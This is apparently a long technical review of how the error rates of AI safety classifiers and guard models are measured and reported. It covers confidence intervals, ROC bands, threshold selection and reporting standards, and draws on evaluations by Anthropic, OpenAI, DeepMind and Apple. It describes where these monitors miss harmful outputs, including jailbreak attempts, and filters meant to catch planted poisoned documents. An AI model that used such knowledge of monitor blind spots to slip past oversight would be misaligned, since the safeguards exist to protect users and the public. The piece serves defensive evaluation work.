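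Monitoring how often a classifier misses harm requires labelled outputs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should warn only when a model's errors increase, not whenever its inputs change. To reduce the labelling, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model. On a question-answering task, this method kept false warnings below the 15% limit set for it. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates a guard's accuracy on new traffic without human labels for that traffic, and warns that systematic errors in the evaluating model carry over into the estimate. When harm is rare, mislabelling one in 1,000 harmless outputs is enough to badly distort the estimate, whether the labels come from a model or from human reviewers.

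## What do published evaluations of safety classifiers report?

A reader can't put an interval around a published error rate without knowing how many harmful and harmless items were used to measure it. Developers often publish the rate without those counts, or with an error bar that covers only one source of error. There appears to be no published simultaneous band for the ROC curve of a safety classifier. The closest substitutes are intervals for the detection rate at one false-alarm rate and for the area under the curve.

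### Flag rates on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tuned most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The precision of that setting depends on how many conversations they used. If they used 10,000, only ten would score above the threshold, and the exact 95% interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If they used 100,000, it would run from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

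A published comparison of four systems gives their refusal rates on live traffic without confidence intervals or traffic counts. The older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of exchanges, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the two-stage classifier 0.036% and the final system 0.050%. If each rate came from 100,000 exchanges, the last two systems would have refused 36 and 50 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. A month of Claude traffic probably contains far more exchanges than that, which would make sampling error negligible, but readers can't check this without the counts.

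The choice of baseline matters more here than sampling error. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers a year earlier. But the older pair refused only 0.073% after being tuned to 0.1% on WildChat. So more than 90% of the apparent improvement came before the new design, perhaps from a stricter threshold, better training or different traffic.

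A classifier's refusal rate on ordinary conversations is also a poor guide to how often it flags harmless requests from specialists. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

To measure detection, the team used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. If that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, a simple binomial interval runs from 1.1% to 1.7%. The real uncertainty is larger because one person's attempts resemble each other. When the team combined two classifiers, it chose their relative weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself, so those results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

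### Recall and precision without a false-alarm rate

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives two other figures for each of the two classifiers that guard against biological misuse of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier checks for anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether that material is dangerous.

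| Classifier | Recall (detection rate) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology or not | 96.0% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
| Dangerous or not, on difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% |

The table in the system card gives neither sample sizes nor intervals. If the 83.8% came from 100 dangerous examples, the exact 95% interval would be about 75% to 91%, and with 1,000 examples it would be about 81% to 86%. Elsewhere, the card gives the number of participants and 95% intervals for a study of whether the agent helps novices, and explains how OpenAI computes intervals for the model's capabilities.

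A reader can recover the false-alarm rate A from the recall D and precision P only by knowing the share π of test items that are positive:

A = D · {(1 − P)/P} · {π/(1 − π)}.

The false-alarm rate in the first test was about 0.35% if 1% of the items concerned biology, and about 8.6% if 20% did. For the second classifier, the rate would be about 5% if 10% of the test items were dangerous and 46% if half were. OpenAI built the first test to resemble live traffic, so the precision measured there could carry over to live use. It filled the second with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the precision measured there does not show how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

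OpenAI chose the first classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%. A measured recall of 96% would show with 95% confidence that the classifier met this target only if the test contained roughly 1,350 biology-related items and OpenAI had fixed the threshold before testing. The labels were synthetic, so recall measures agreement with an automatic labeller.

Dangerous material gets through if either of the two classifiers misses it. If their errors were independent and both rates applied to the same material, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of it. The true figure could well be higher, because OpenAI deliberately chose a difficult second test. A single test of the whole system would measure the combined rate directly.

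These numbers date from July 2025, so they show how OpenAI reported its results rather than how its current classifiers perform. For the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes additional systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. Their errors would have to be counted by a different unit, such as the user or the account, because a pattern across conversations can't be judged from a single output.

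### Error bars with two meanings

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw 95% error bars, but these measure different things for different classifiers. A probe's training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so different seeds give somewhat different probes. The team trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. The error bar for a probe shows how much the test error would vary if someone repeated both the training and the selection.

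To compute the error bar, the team fitted a smooth distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test errors. It then drew 100 artificial pairs from that distribution, recorded the test error of the pair with the lowest validation error, and repeated the draw 20,000 times. The bar covers the middle 95% of the recorded test errors. Without smoothing, resampling would keep selecting the same few seeds.

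A language model used as a classifier has no such seeds, and the team ran it once with random sampling switched off. Its error bar comes from the binomial variance of each error rate, so it reflects only the uncertainty from the test set's limited size.

The probe's error bar therefore leaves out test-set error, while the language model's bar includes only that error, so comparing the two on one chart can mislead. An operator who has already chosen a probe no longer faces uncertainty about the seed, but needs to know how well the test prompts represent future prompts. A researcher choosing a design needs both kinds of uncertainty. The team reports that its selected design beat simple linear probes in every bootstrap sample. This is strong evidence about those test prompts, but the resampling did not include any others.

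DeepMind also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. To compute the error bar, the team approximated the combination's error as an average of the two classifiers' errors, weighted by how many prompts each handles. But the combination's measured error was lower than that of either classifier alone, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two. The language model receives only the prompts the probe is uncertain about, so its average error on all prompts is the wrong input. Resampling the test prompts and rerunning the combination on each resample would avoid this approximation.

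The main table of error rates has no error bars, so they have to be calculated from the sample sizes. DeepMind lists 1,718 test attacks hidden in very long prompts, but the error rates for these attacks seem to be based on only 231. The selected probe's miss rate of 3.03% equals 7 out of 231, and nearly all the other rates are also multiples of 1/231. The team removed prompts that overlapped with the training data, which probably explains the smaller number. With 7 misses among 231 attacks, the exact interval for the miss rate is 1.2% to 6.1%, whereas the same rate among 1,718 would give about 2.3% to 4.0%.

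### Detection at a chosen false-alarm rate

Classifiers are easier to compare at the same false-alarm rate. Ovalle and colleagues evaluate Iris at a 5% false-alarm rate and publish the counts. Iris caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful requests (78.6%) and 969 of 1,040 harmful responses (93.2%). The test also contained 1,716 safe requests and 3,298 safe responses.

The team set each threshold on the same items it used to measure detection. To check whether this inflated the results, it repeated the comparison with five-fold cross-validation over 20 random splits, keeping each conversation's items in the same fold. No model's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points. Cross-validation addresses the reuse of items but not sampling error, because every split draws on the same conversations.

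The counts allow a rough estimate of sampling error. For requests, detection rises by ten points between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, so the curve's slope at 5% is probably at least 2. The 95% margin of error, including the error in placing the threshold, is then at least 3 points for requests and, by the same calculation, about 1.7 points for responses. Iris's lead of more than 12 points over the next best model is much larger than either margin.

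Differences within categories are less certain. Iris caught 96 of 157 requests about chemical weapons, while the best competitor caught 103. That competitor was the best of eight configurations in this category, and picking the best one after the test favours configurations that did well by chance.

Ovalle and colleagues also report a partial area under the curve of 72.8% for requests, which here is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Detection is between 78.6% and 88.6% at false-alarm rates from 5% to 10%, so it must average between about 57% and 67% below 5%. The partial area therefore gives some information about stricter thresholds, but not about a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to only one false alarm among the safe requests in the test.

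These counts are enough to build a crude simultaneous band. At the 5% and 10% thresholds, Iris flagged about 85 and 171 safe requests and caught 1,162 and 1,310 harmful ones. With exact confidence limits and a Bonferroni correction, the detection rate is at most about 81% for false-alarm rates up to 3.7%, and at most 91% up to 8.2%. It is at least 76% for false-alarm rates of 6.5% or more, and at least 86% from 12%. There is no useful lower limit at a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, because the true rates at both thresholds could be higher than 5%. Counts from one stricter threshold would provide that limit. All these limits assume that requests are independent, so they would be too narrow if several requests came from the same conversation.

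### Four false alarms

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) shows how little a test may reveal at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The system screens plans for editing genomes, including plans that AI agents write. Part of the evaluation tested a classifier for toxin-like proteins on 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless proteins. The released screen uses a simpler method, so these results do not describe its performance.

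With 362 harmless proteins, the measured false-alarm rate can change only in steps of 0.276 percentage points. Three false alarms give 0.829% and four give 1.105%, so no threshold gives exactly 1%. The team chose a threshold that gave four false alarms and reported the actual rate. At that threshold, the classifier caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins, with a 95% interval of 43% to 89%.

A binomial interval that treated the threshold as fixed and the proteins as independent would run only from about 68% to 76%. Ali and colleagues resampled whole clusters of similar proteins, which widens the interval. For a variant of the classifier, they also reset the threshold in every resample, and they explain that there were too few harmless proteins to set it precisely. That variant's area under the curve had an interval of 0.973 to 0.993, but the interval for its detection rate at the same false-alarm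 rate ran from 2% to 91%, so reporting only the area would have made the evaluation look very precise.

The same caution applies to most published false-alarm rates. The table gives exact 95% intervals for four of them, using counts derived from the published percentages and assuming the items are independent.

| Evaluation | Harmless items | False alarms | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
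| Ovalle and colleagues, responses | 3,298 | 164 | 5.0% | 4.3 to 5.8% |
| Kramár and colleagues, very long prompts | 812 | 10 | 1.2% | 0.6 to 2.3% |
| Tuzhykov, English messages | 698 | 9 | 1.3% | 0.6 to 2.4% |
| Ali and colleagues, proteins | 362 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.3 to 2.8% |

The upper limit on a classifier's error rate can depend more on how many test cases are independent than on how many there are. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals if the plans are independent. But Ali and colleagues generated all 288 from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of one gene. Treating them as three independent plans raises the limit to 63.2%. They report both limits and do not claim that either applies to real use.

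### An outside test of a commercial service

Tuzhykov tested a commercial message filter, Tuteliq Detect, on 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations in six categories. The study reports intervals for the detection and false-alarm rates in each harm category and each language group. In English, the filter caught 88.6% of harmful cases overall (95% interval 86.1 to 90.7%) and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones (0.7 to 2.4%). A software company commissioned the study, and Tuzhykov released the test cases and code.

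For messages that try to manipulate people into giving up information or access, Tuzhykov's worst-case precision is 8.3% if 1% of messages are harmful, 32.1% at 5%, and 49.9% at 10%. At the running example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same method gives a worst-case precision of about 0.09%. Readers can repeat this calculation for any platform because the intervals for both error rates are published.

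The area under the curve does not measure how a filter performs at its operating point. For gambling harm, the filter's risk score ranked every harmful English case above every harmless one, so the area was 1.000, but the filter's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful cases. A lower cutoff would have caught them all in this test without a false alarm. The bootstrap interval for the area ran from 1.000 to 1.000, which wrongly implies no uncertainty, as a bootstrap interval also does when the observed count is zero.

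Tuzhykov ran the whole test three times on the same software version, and the filter changed its decision on 74 cases (3.2%). A confidence interval from a single run accounts for this randomness if the cases are independent, but it doesn't account for software updates. The company released new versions almost daily during the study, so Tuzhykov names the exact version tested.

### Missing false-alarm rates

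Some evaluations omit the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of filters for systems that fetch documents to help a language model answer questions. The filters try to remove false documents that an attacker has planted in the collection. Twelve evaluations did not report that false-alarm rate, and only one gave a measure of ranking such as the area under the curve. These filters screen a model's sources rather than its outputs, but in both cases a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything also catches every harmful item.

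Kumar and Sahaym ran several filters on four document collections. Two filters had a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but one wrongly removed 0.3% of genuine documents and the other 10.3%. Two filters with no stated target wrongly removed 24.4% and 42.0%. A stated target is therefore not a reliable guide to a filter's measured false-alarm rate.

They also padded planted medical documents with shuffled words to make them as long as genuine ones. Their own classifier still had an area under the curve of 0.953, but at its original threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents. With the threshold reset for a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 32.1%. Most of the drop in detection came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, which the area under the curve does not measure.

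### Reporting standards and legal duties

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* addresses the lack of an agreed way to compare safeguards. It makes seven recommendations, including that developers use shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separate reports for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

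This would make results easier to compare, but dividing the data leaves fewer items for estimating each rate. Iris, for example, caught 85 of 97 harmful responses about biological weapons, or 87.6%. The exact interval for that rate is about 79% to 93%, compared with about 91% to 95% for all harmful responses at the same threshold. A shared benchmark with 1,000 benign prompts could at best show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.3%. GovAI's proposed benchmarks would have to be much larger than most current tests to be useful for classifiers that refuse one conversation in a thousand.

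Reporting standards for the capabilities of AI models are more developed than those for safety classifiers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. It covers what a model can do, not classifier error rates, which concern what the safeguards let through.

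Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services above a certain size to report at least once a year on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. The Act itself does not specify a formula, sample size or confidence level for these indicators.

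A platform could, for instance, divide the number of automated removals it reversed on appeal by its total number of automated removals. That figure is not a false-alarm rate, because its denominator contains only flagged items. It also omits wrongful removals that nobody appealed and doesn't measure undetected harm.

The duty may not cover classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers, because the Act defines content moderation as action against material that a service's users provide, and the company's own model writes those answers. If a user posts an answer on a social network, the user has provided it, so the Act covers the network's moderation of that post even if it does not cover the chatbot's own classifier.

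## Is a band for the whole curve more informative than one reported threshold?

A simultaneous band is more informative than one tested threshold if the reader might use a different threshold, or if the developer chose the reported one after seeing the results. An operator who fixed the threshold before the test and means to keep it doesn't need the rest of the curve, and would get wider limits from the band than from an interval for that threshold alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 95% limits for the invented classifier's detection rate are about 85% and 95% if the evaluator fixed that rate beforehand, but 72% and 98% from the Berk–Jones band.

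### When one threshold is enough

Most of an ROC curve describes thresholds that nobody would use. For the invented classifier, all the plausible thresholds lie in the leftmost 1% of the plot. A published band may leave that region out, as Li and Yu's does.

Some systems have no single curve to put a band around. A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has one operating point. A two-stage system, such as the one in which Anthropic's probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, has an operating point for every pair of thresholds. The evaluator can fix the first threshold and vary the second, but the resulting curve ends at the first stage's detection and false-alarm rates, because the second stage never receives the outputs that the first one cleared. The evaluator can instead plot the best detection rate of any pair at each false-alarm rate, but that curve overstates performance,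 because the evaluator chose each point for doing well on the test set. Fixing one pair of thresholds in advance and testing it on new data avoids both problems.

A single tested threshold also gives some information about the others, because an ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises. The exact limits at the invented classifier's operating threshold imply a detection rate of at least 84% at any false-alarm rate above 0.16%, and at most 94% at any false-alarm rate below 0.06%. But an operator can't work out from these limits how much more harm the classifier would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

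### Choosing the threshold on the test data

The case for a band is stronger when the developer picks the threshold that did best in the test. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the developer of the invented classifier chooses the threshold with the lowest estimated loss, measured in false alarms. Near the best threshold, the estimated loss behaves roughly like a parabola plus a random walk, a process whose average minimum is known. By this approximation, the lowest estimated loss averages about 7,300 false alarms per million outputs, but the true loss at the chosen threshold averages about 8,500. Most of the difference comes from overstating the detection rate by about one percentage point. An ordinary 95% interval for the loss at the chosen threshold would exclude the true value in roughly one test in eight, instead of one in twenty.

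Medical data show a similar effect. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 44,503 people who had completed a depression questionnaire, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 artificial studies at each of several sample sizes and, for each study, selected the cutoff with the highest sum of detection rate and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). The best cutoff for the whole pool was 8.

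| People in each study | Range of chosen cutoffs | Average overstatement of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | – | 4.9 points |
| 500 | – | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

When every study used a cutoff of 8, the average error in the detection rate was less than one point at every study size. Specificity stayed within one point in both cases, partly because the studies had about nine people without depression for every person with it. A safety test set has the same imbalance, so the detection rate is again most prone to error.

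Guard models offer more ways to choose thresholds. Lenin and colleagues found that setting separate thresholds for each benchmark raised the average F1 by about three points. Some of that gain may reflect real differences between benchmarks, but in deployment there is no way to know which benchmark a conversation resembles, so they used one rule for all six English benchmarks, which hold 12,347 responses in total. They still chose the rule's two thresholds by a grid search on those same benchmarks, so the published results are probably slightly optimistic.

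Testing the chosen threshold on fresh data removes this bias but leaves less data for the test. If the developer chooses the threshold on half of the invented test set and tests it on the other half, 90 detections among 100 harmful outputs give an exact interval of 82% to 95% for the detection rate. Using the whole test set, with a correction for four thresholds listed in advance, gives 83% to 95%. The two methods also give almost the same intervals for the false-alarm rate. The correction gives readers reliable results at all four thresholds, but splitting the data lets the developer consider any threshold, including those not on the list.

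### Reasoning before the verdict

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) showed how much a comparison of classifiers can depend on the threshold. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and had it either write out its reasoning before the verdict or give the verdict directly. In both cases, the score was the probability the model assigned to "unsafe".

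Averaged over nine test sets, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it lowered the detection rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. The team also tested Lynx-8B, a model that flags answers that are unfaithful to the documents they should rely on.

| False-alarm rate | Safety: no reasoning | Safety: reasoning | Lynx-8B: no reasoning | Lynx-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
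| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% | – | – |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| 15% | – | – | 71.6% | 77.9% |

For Lynx-8B, the curves cross between false alarm rates of 3% and 5%, so the better mode depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. For the safety model, the average curves don't cross at any of the published rates, and the average area under the curve is also smaller with reasoning (0.855) than without it (0.884).

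Reasoning can still raise accuracy because accuracy is measured at a single threshold, here a score of 0.5, which may suit one mode better than the other. On OpenAI's moderation test set, accuracy was 66.6% without reasoning and 81.4% with it. About 31% of the prompts in that set are harmful, so the published detection rates imply that accuracy would be about 89% without reasoning and 83% with it if each mode's threshold were set for 5% false alarms. Reasoning appeared better on this test set because the default threshold was a poor fit for the mode without reasoning.

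*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) also used a threshold of 0.5 and found that reasoning lowered F1 for every model it tested. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which supplied Apple's training data, reports mainly F1 and finds that its reasoning guards do better than earlier guards. Each of these results describes a single operating point, so none shows whether a guard would catch more harm with or without reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate.

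Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of detection to the effect of reasoning on the model's confidence. They stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, this probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Averaged over false alarms, it also rose steadily towards 100%. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes more often had intermediate scores.

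Detection falls because some harmless items move above harmful ones in score. Extreme scores alone don't reduce it, because stretching a scale leaves the ROC curve unchanged. On XSTest, a set of responses to prompts that may only sound dangerous, the reasoning mode caught 76 of 78 harmful responses at its default threshold and flagged 66 of 368 harmless ones. With the threshold raised to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught only two harmful responses. Either the most confident "unsafe" verdicts were nearly all wrong, or so many responses had almost the same score that no threshold could separate them.

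Ties are a more obvious problem when a model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. If more than 1% of harmless items share the highest number, the operator cannot flag any item without exceeding a 1% limit on false alarms. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, stated confidence gave a detection rate of zero at 1% false alarms on several test sets, while token probabilities gave a positive rate on all of them.

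### Three harmless responses

The 1% threshold depends on very few items in the smaller test sets. The numbers of harmless and harmful items in the table follow from the published error rates. (For XSTest, *WildGuard* (2024) gives 368 harmful and 78 harmless responses, but the labels appear to be swapped, since Lenin and colleagues list 17.5% of the responses as unsafe.)

| Test set | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless items above the 1% threshold | 95% range for the true false-alarm rate | Detection without reasoning | Detection with reasoning |
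|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafety | 127 | 232 | 1 | 0.2 to 4.3% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| HarmBench | 329 | 273 | 3 | 0.3 to 2.6% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| XSTest | 368 | 78 | 3 | 0.3 to 2.4% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| ToxicChat | About 2,490 | 362 | 24 | 0.6 to 1.4% | 63.0% | 27.3% |

A few responses can greatly change the detection rate reported at one threshold. With reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 25.6% of the harmful XSTest responses at 1% false alarms and 92.3% at 3%, although the higher rate meant flagging only eight more harmless responses. In a separate experiment that also asked the model to state its confidence, detection at 1% false alarms, still measured by token probabilities, was 73.1%.

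At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no harmless items in the three smaller sets can score above the threshold, so the published detection rate is the share of harmful items that score above the highest-scoring harmless item.

Chegini and colleagues computed the averages of 40.0% and 13.8% by setting a separate threshold on each of the nine test sets and weighting the results by the size of the set. An operator who used one threshold for all nine sets would get different rates, so a band around the average would not describe the ROC curve of any classifier that could be deployed.

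### Would a band have separated the two modes?

On ToxicChat, which has the most harmless items in the table, a band would probably have separated the curves with and without reasoning. The published detection rates on either side of a 1% false alarm rate give a rough slope for each curve. With these slopes and a margin of three standard errors, which is about right for a band over a limited range, the limits on the detection rate at 1% false alarms are about 52% to 74% without reasoning and 9% to 45% with it.

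The result on XSTest is less clear, even though the estimates are 78% and zero. If an evaluator uses exact confidence limits at the four published thresholds for each mode, there are 32 limits (two modes, four thresholds, two classes and two tails), so each gets an error probability of 0.05/32.

- Without reasoning, the strictest threshold flagged no harmless responses and 43 harmful ones. Its true false-alarm rate is at most 1.74%, and its detection rate is at least 38%.
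- With reasoning, the laxest threshold flagged 18 harmless responses, if none of the scores are tied, and two harmful ones. Its true false-alarm rate is at least about 2.2%, and its detection rate is at most 13%.

At false-alarm rates between about 1.8% and 2.1%, detection is at least 38% without reasoning and at most 13% with it. At 1%, however, the lower limit without reasoning is zero, because even the strictest threshold might have a true false-alarm rate above 1%. With this many limits, a test needs about 640 harmless items to give a lower limit above zero for detection at 1%, and XSTest, HarmBench and AegisSafety are all too small.

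AegisSafety also shows how weak the evidence for a crossing can be. Both modes detect 56.0% of harmful prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate, and reasoning leads 73.7% to 61.6% at 5%. These rates allow three and six harmless prompts to be flagged, respectively. Three prompts are too few to establish where the true curves cross.

The wider pattern in the study is better supported. In all eight general-purpose models that the team tested without further training, average detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was also lower with reasoning, by 2 to 24 points. These results share the same test items, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the effect is limited to one model. But on CovidQA, a test of answers about the coronavirus, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection of unfaithful answers from 26.6% to 70.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning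 gave 79.2%.

### A band for the difference

Two separate bands are a poor way to compare two classifiers tested on the same items, because their estimated ROC curves tend to rise and fall together and separate bands don't account for this.

Suppose a second classifier catches 170 of the 200 harmful outputs in the invented test set, compared with 180 for the first. Let b be the number that only the first catches and c the number that only the second catches. With both thresholds fixed, the variance of the difference in detection rates is

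{b + c − (b − c)²/n_pos} / n_pos².

If the first classifier catches 10 harmful outputs that the second misses (b = 10), and the second catches none that the first misses (c = 0), the 95% margin on the 5-point difference is 3 points. If b = 20 and c = 10, the margin is 5.3 points. The detection rates are the same in both cases, but only the smaller margin gives clear evidence that the first classifier is better. A reader cannot use two published points or two published bands to tell which case applies.

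If the evaluator fixes the false-alarm rate instead, the errors in placing the two thresholds add to the variance. These errors also partly cancel if the same harmless outputs score highly on both classifiers.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver extend this calculation to a whole curve for their drug-screening data. They estimate how the errors at every pair of points vary together, within each scoring method and between the two methods. They then find the multiplier by simulation, as for a single studentised band. In their tests, the small-count adjustment again gave the best balance of coverage and width. On real data, the band for the difference showed that one method was worse than both others when chemists tested between 2% and 50% of the compounds. The band was only moderately wider than separate intervals for each point.

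They also show how correcting for several comparisons can change a conclusion. With 10% of compounds tested, the combined score's lead over the best single method had a p-value of 0.02 by itself and 0.06 after a correction for the nine comparisons in the table.

Apple's published results on ToxicChat do not include b and c, but they do limit the possible error. Under the least favourable correlation between the two modes, three standard errors come to about 28 points. The difference in detection at 1% false alarms is 36 points, so it exceeds three standard errors even in that case. On test sets where the two modes are closer, a reader would need b and c.

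Some readers want to know whether one classifier is better at every threshold. If its ROC curve is never lower than the other's, nobody has a reason to prefer the other, however they weigh missed harms against false alarms. Hsu and Lieli test this claim by finding the false-alarm rate where the supposedly worse classifier has its largest lead, measured in standard errors. They reject the claim if that lead is larger than chance would explain. But the test will also fail to reject the claim if the test set is too small, so passing does not prove that one classifier is always better. To show that it is better over a range of false-alarm rates, the evaluator needs a band for the difference between the curves whose lower limit stays above zero throughout that range.

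### Reports between a point and a full band

A restricted-range band suits an operator who has not yet chosen a threshold but knows roughly how many false alarms are acceptable. The band remains valid if the operator later moves the threshold within that range, provided the evaluator fixed the range before the test. In Apple's hallucination test, a band for the difference between the two modes' ROC curves over false-alarm rates from 1% to 5% would address whether the modes' ranking really reverses.

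A few thresholds declared in advance suit an operator who is considering specific settings, such as a strict one for blocking and a lax one for review. For four detection rates, the Bonferroni correction uses a margin of 2.50 standard errors instead of 1.96. The studentised method needs about 2.4 at the invented classifier's four thresholds, which is only slightly narrower because there are so few thresholds. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) describes the studentised method as the narrowest choice in a class that includes Bonferroni, and notes that its multiplier grows slowly as thresholds are added. A reader who wants a threshold between two of the reported ones gets only the loose limits that follow from the curve never falling.

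Levis and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy at every possible cutoff. This works well for a questionnaire with 28 possible scores, and it lets later researchers pool many studies at the same cutoff. It also stops developers from publishing only their best result. However, a reader who picks the best-looking cutoff still needs to correct for that selection.

Releasing the score and label of every test item gives readers the most freedom, because they can weight misses and false alarms as they see fit, choose their own range and build whichever band they trust. If two developers score the same items and publish matching identifiers, anyone can calculate b and c and build a band for the difference. Ash and Hughes-Oliver could do this because an earlier team had released its screening data, a practice they describe as rare in their field. Developers can release scores without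 the harmful text, although readers then cannot check the labels. If the test set contains several variants of one prompt, developers also need to release group identifiers.

Readers who search released scores for a good threshold face the same bias as a developer who does so. Released scores also do not make a small test set more informative. A reanalysis of XSTest at a 1% false-alarm rate would still depend on the scores of three or four harmless responses.
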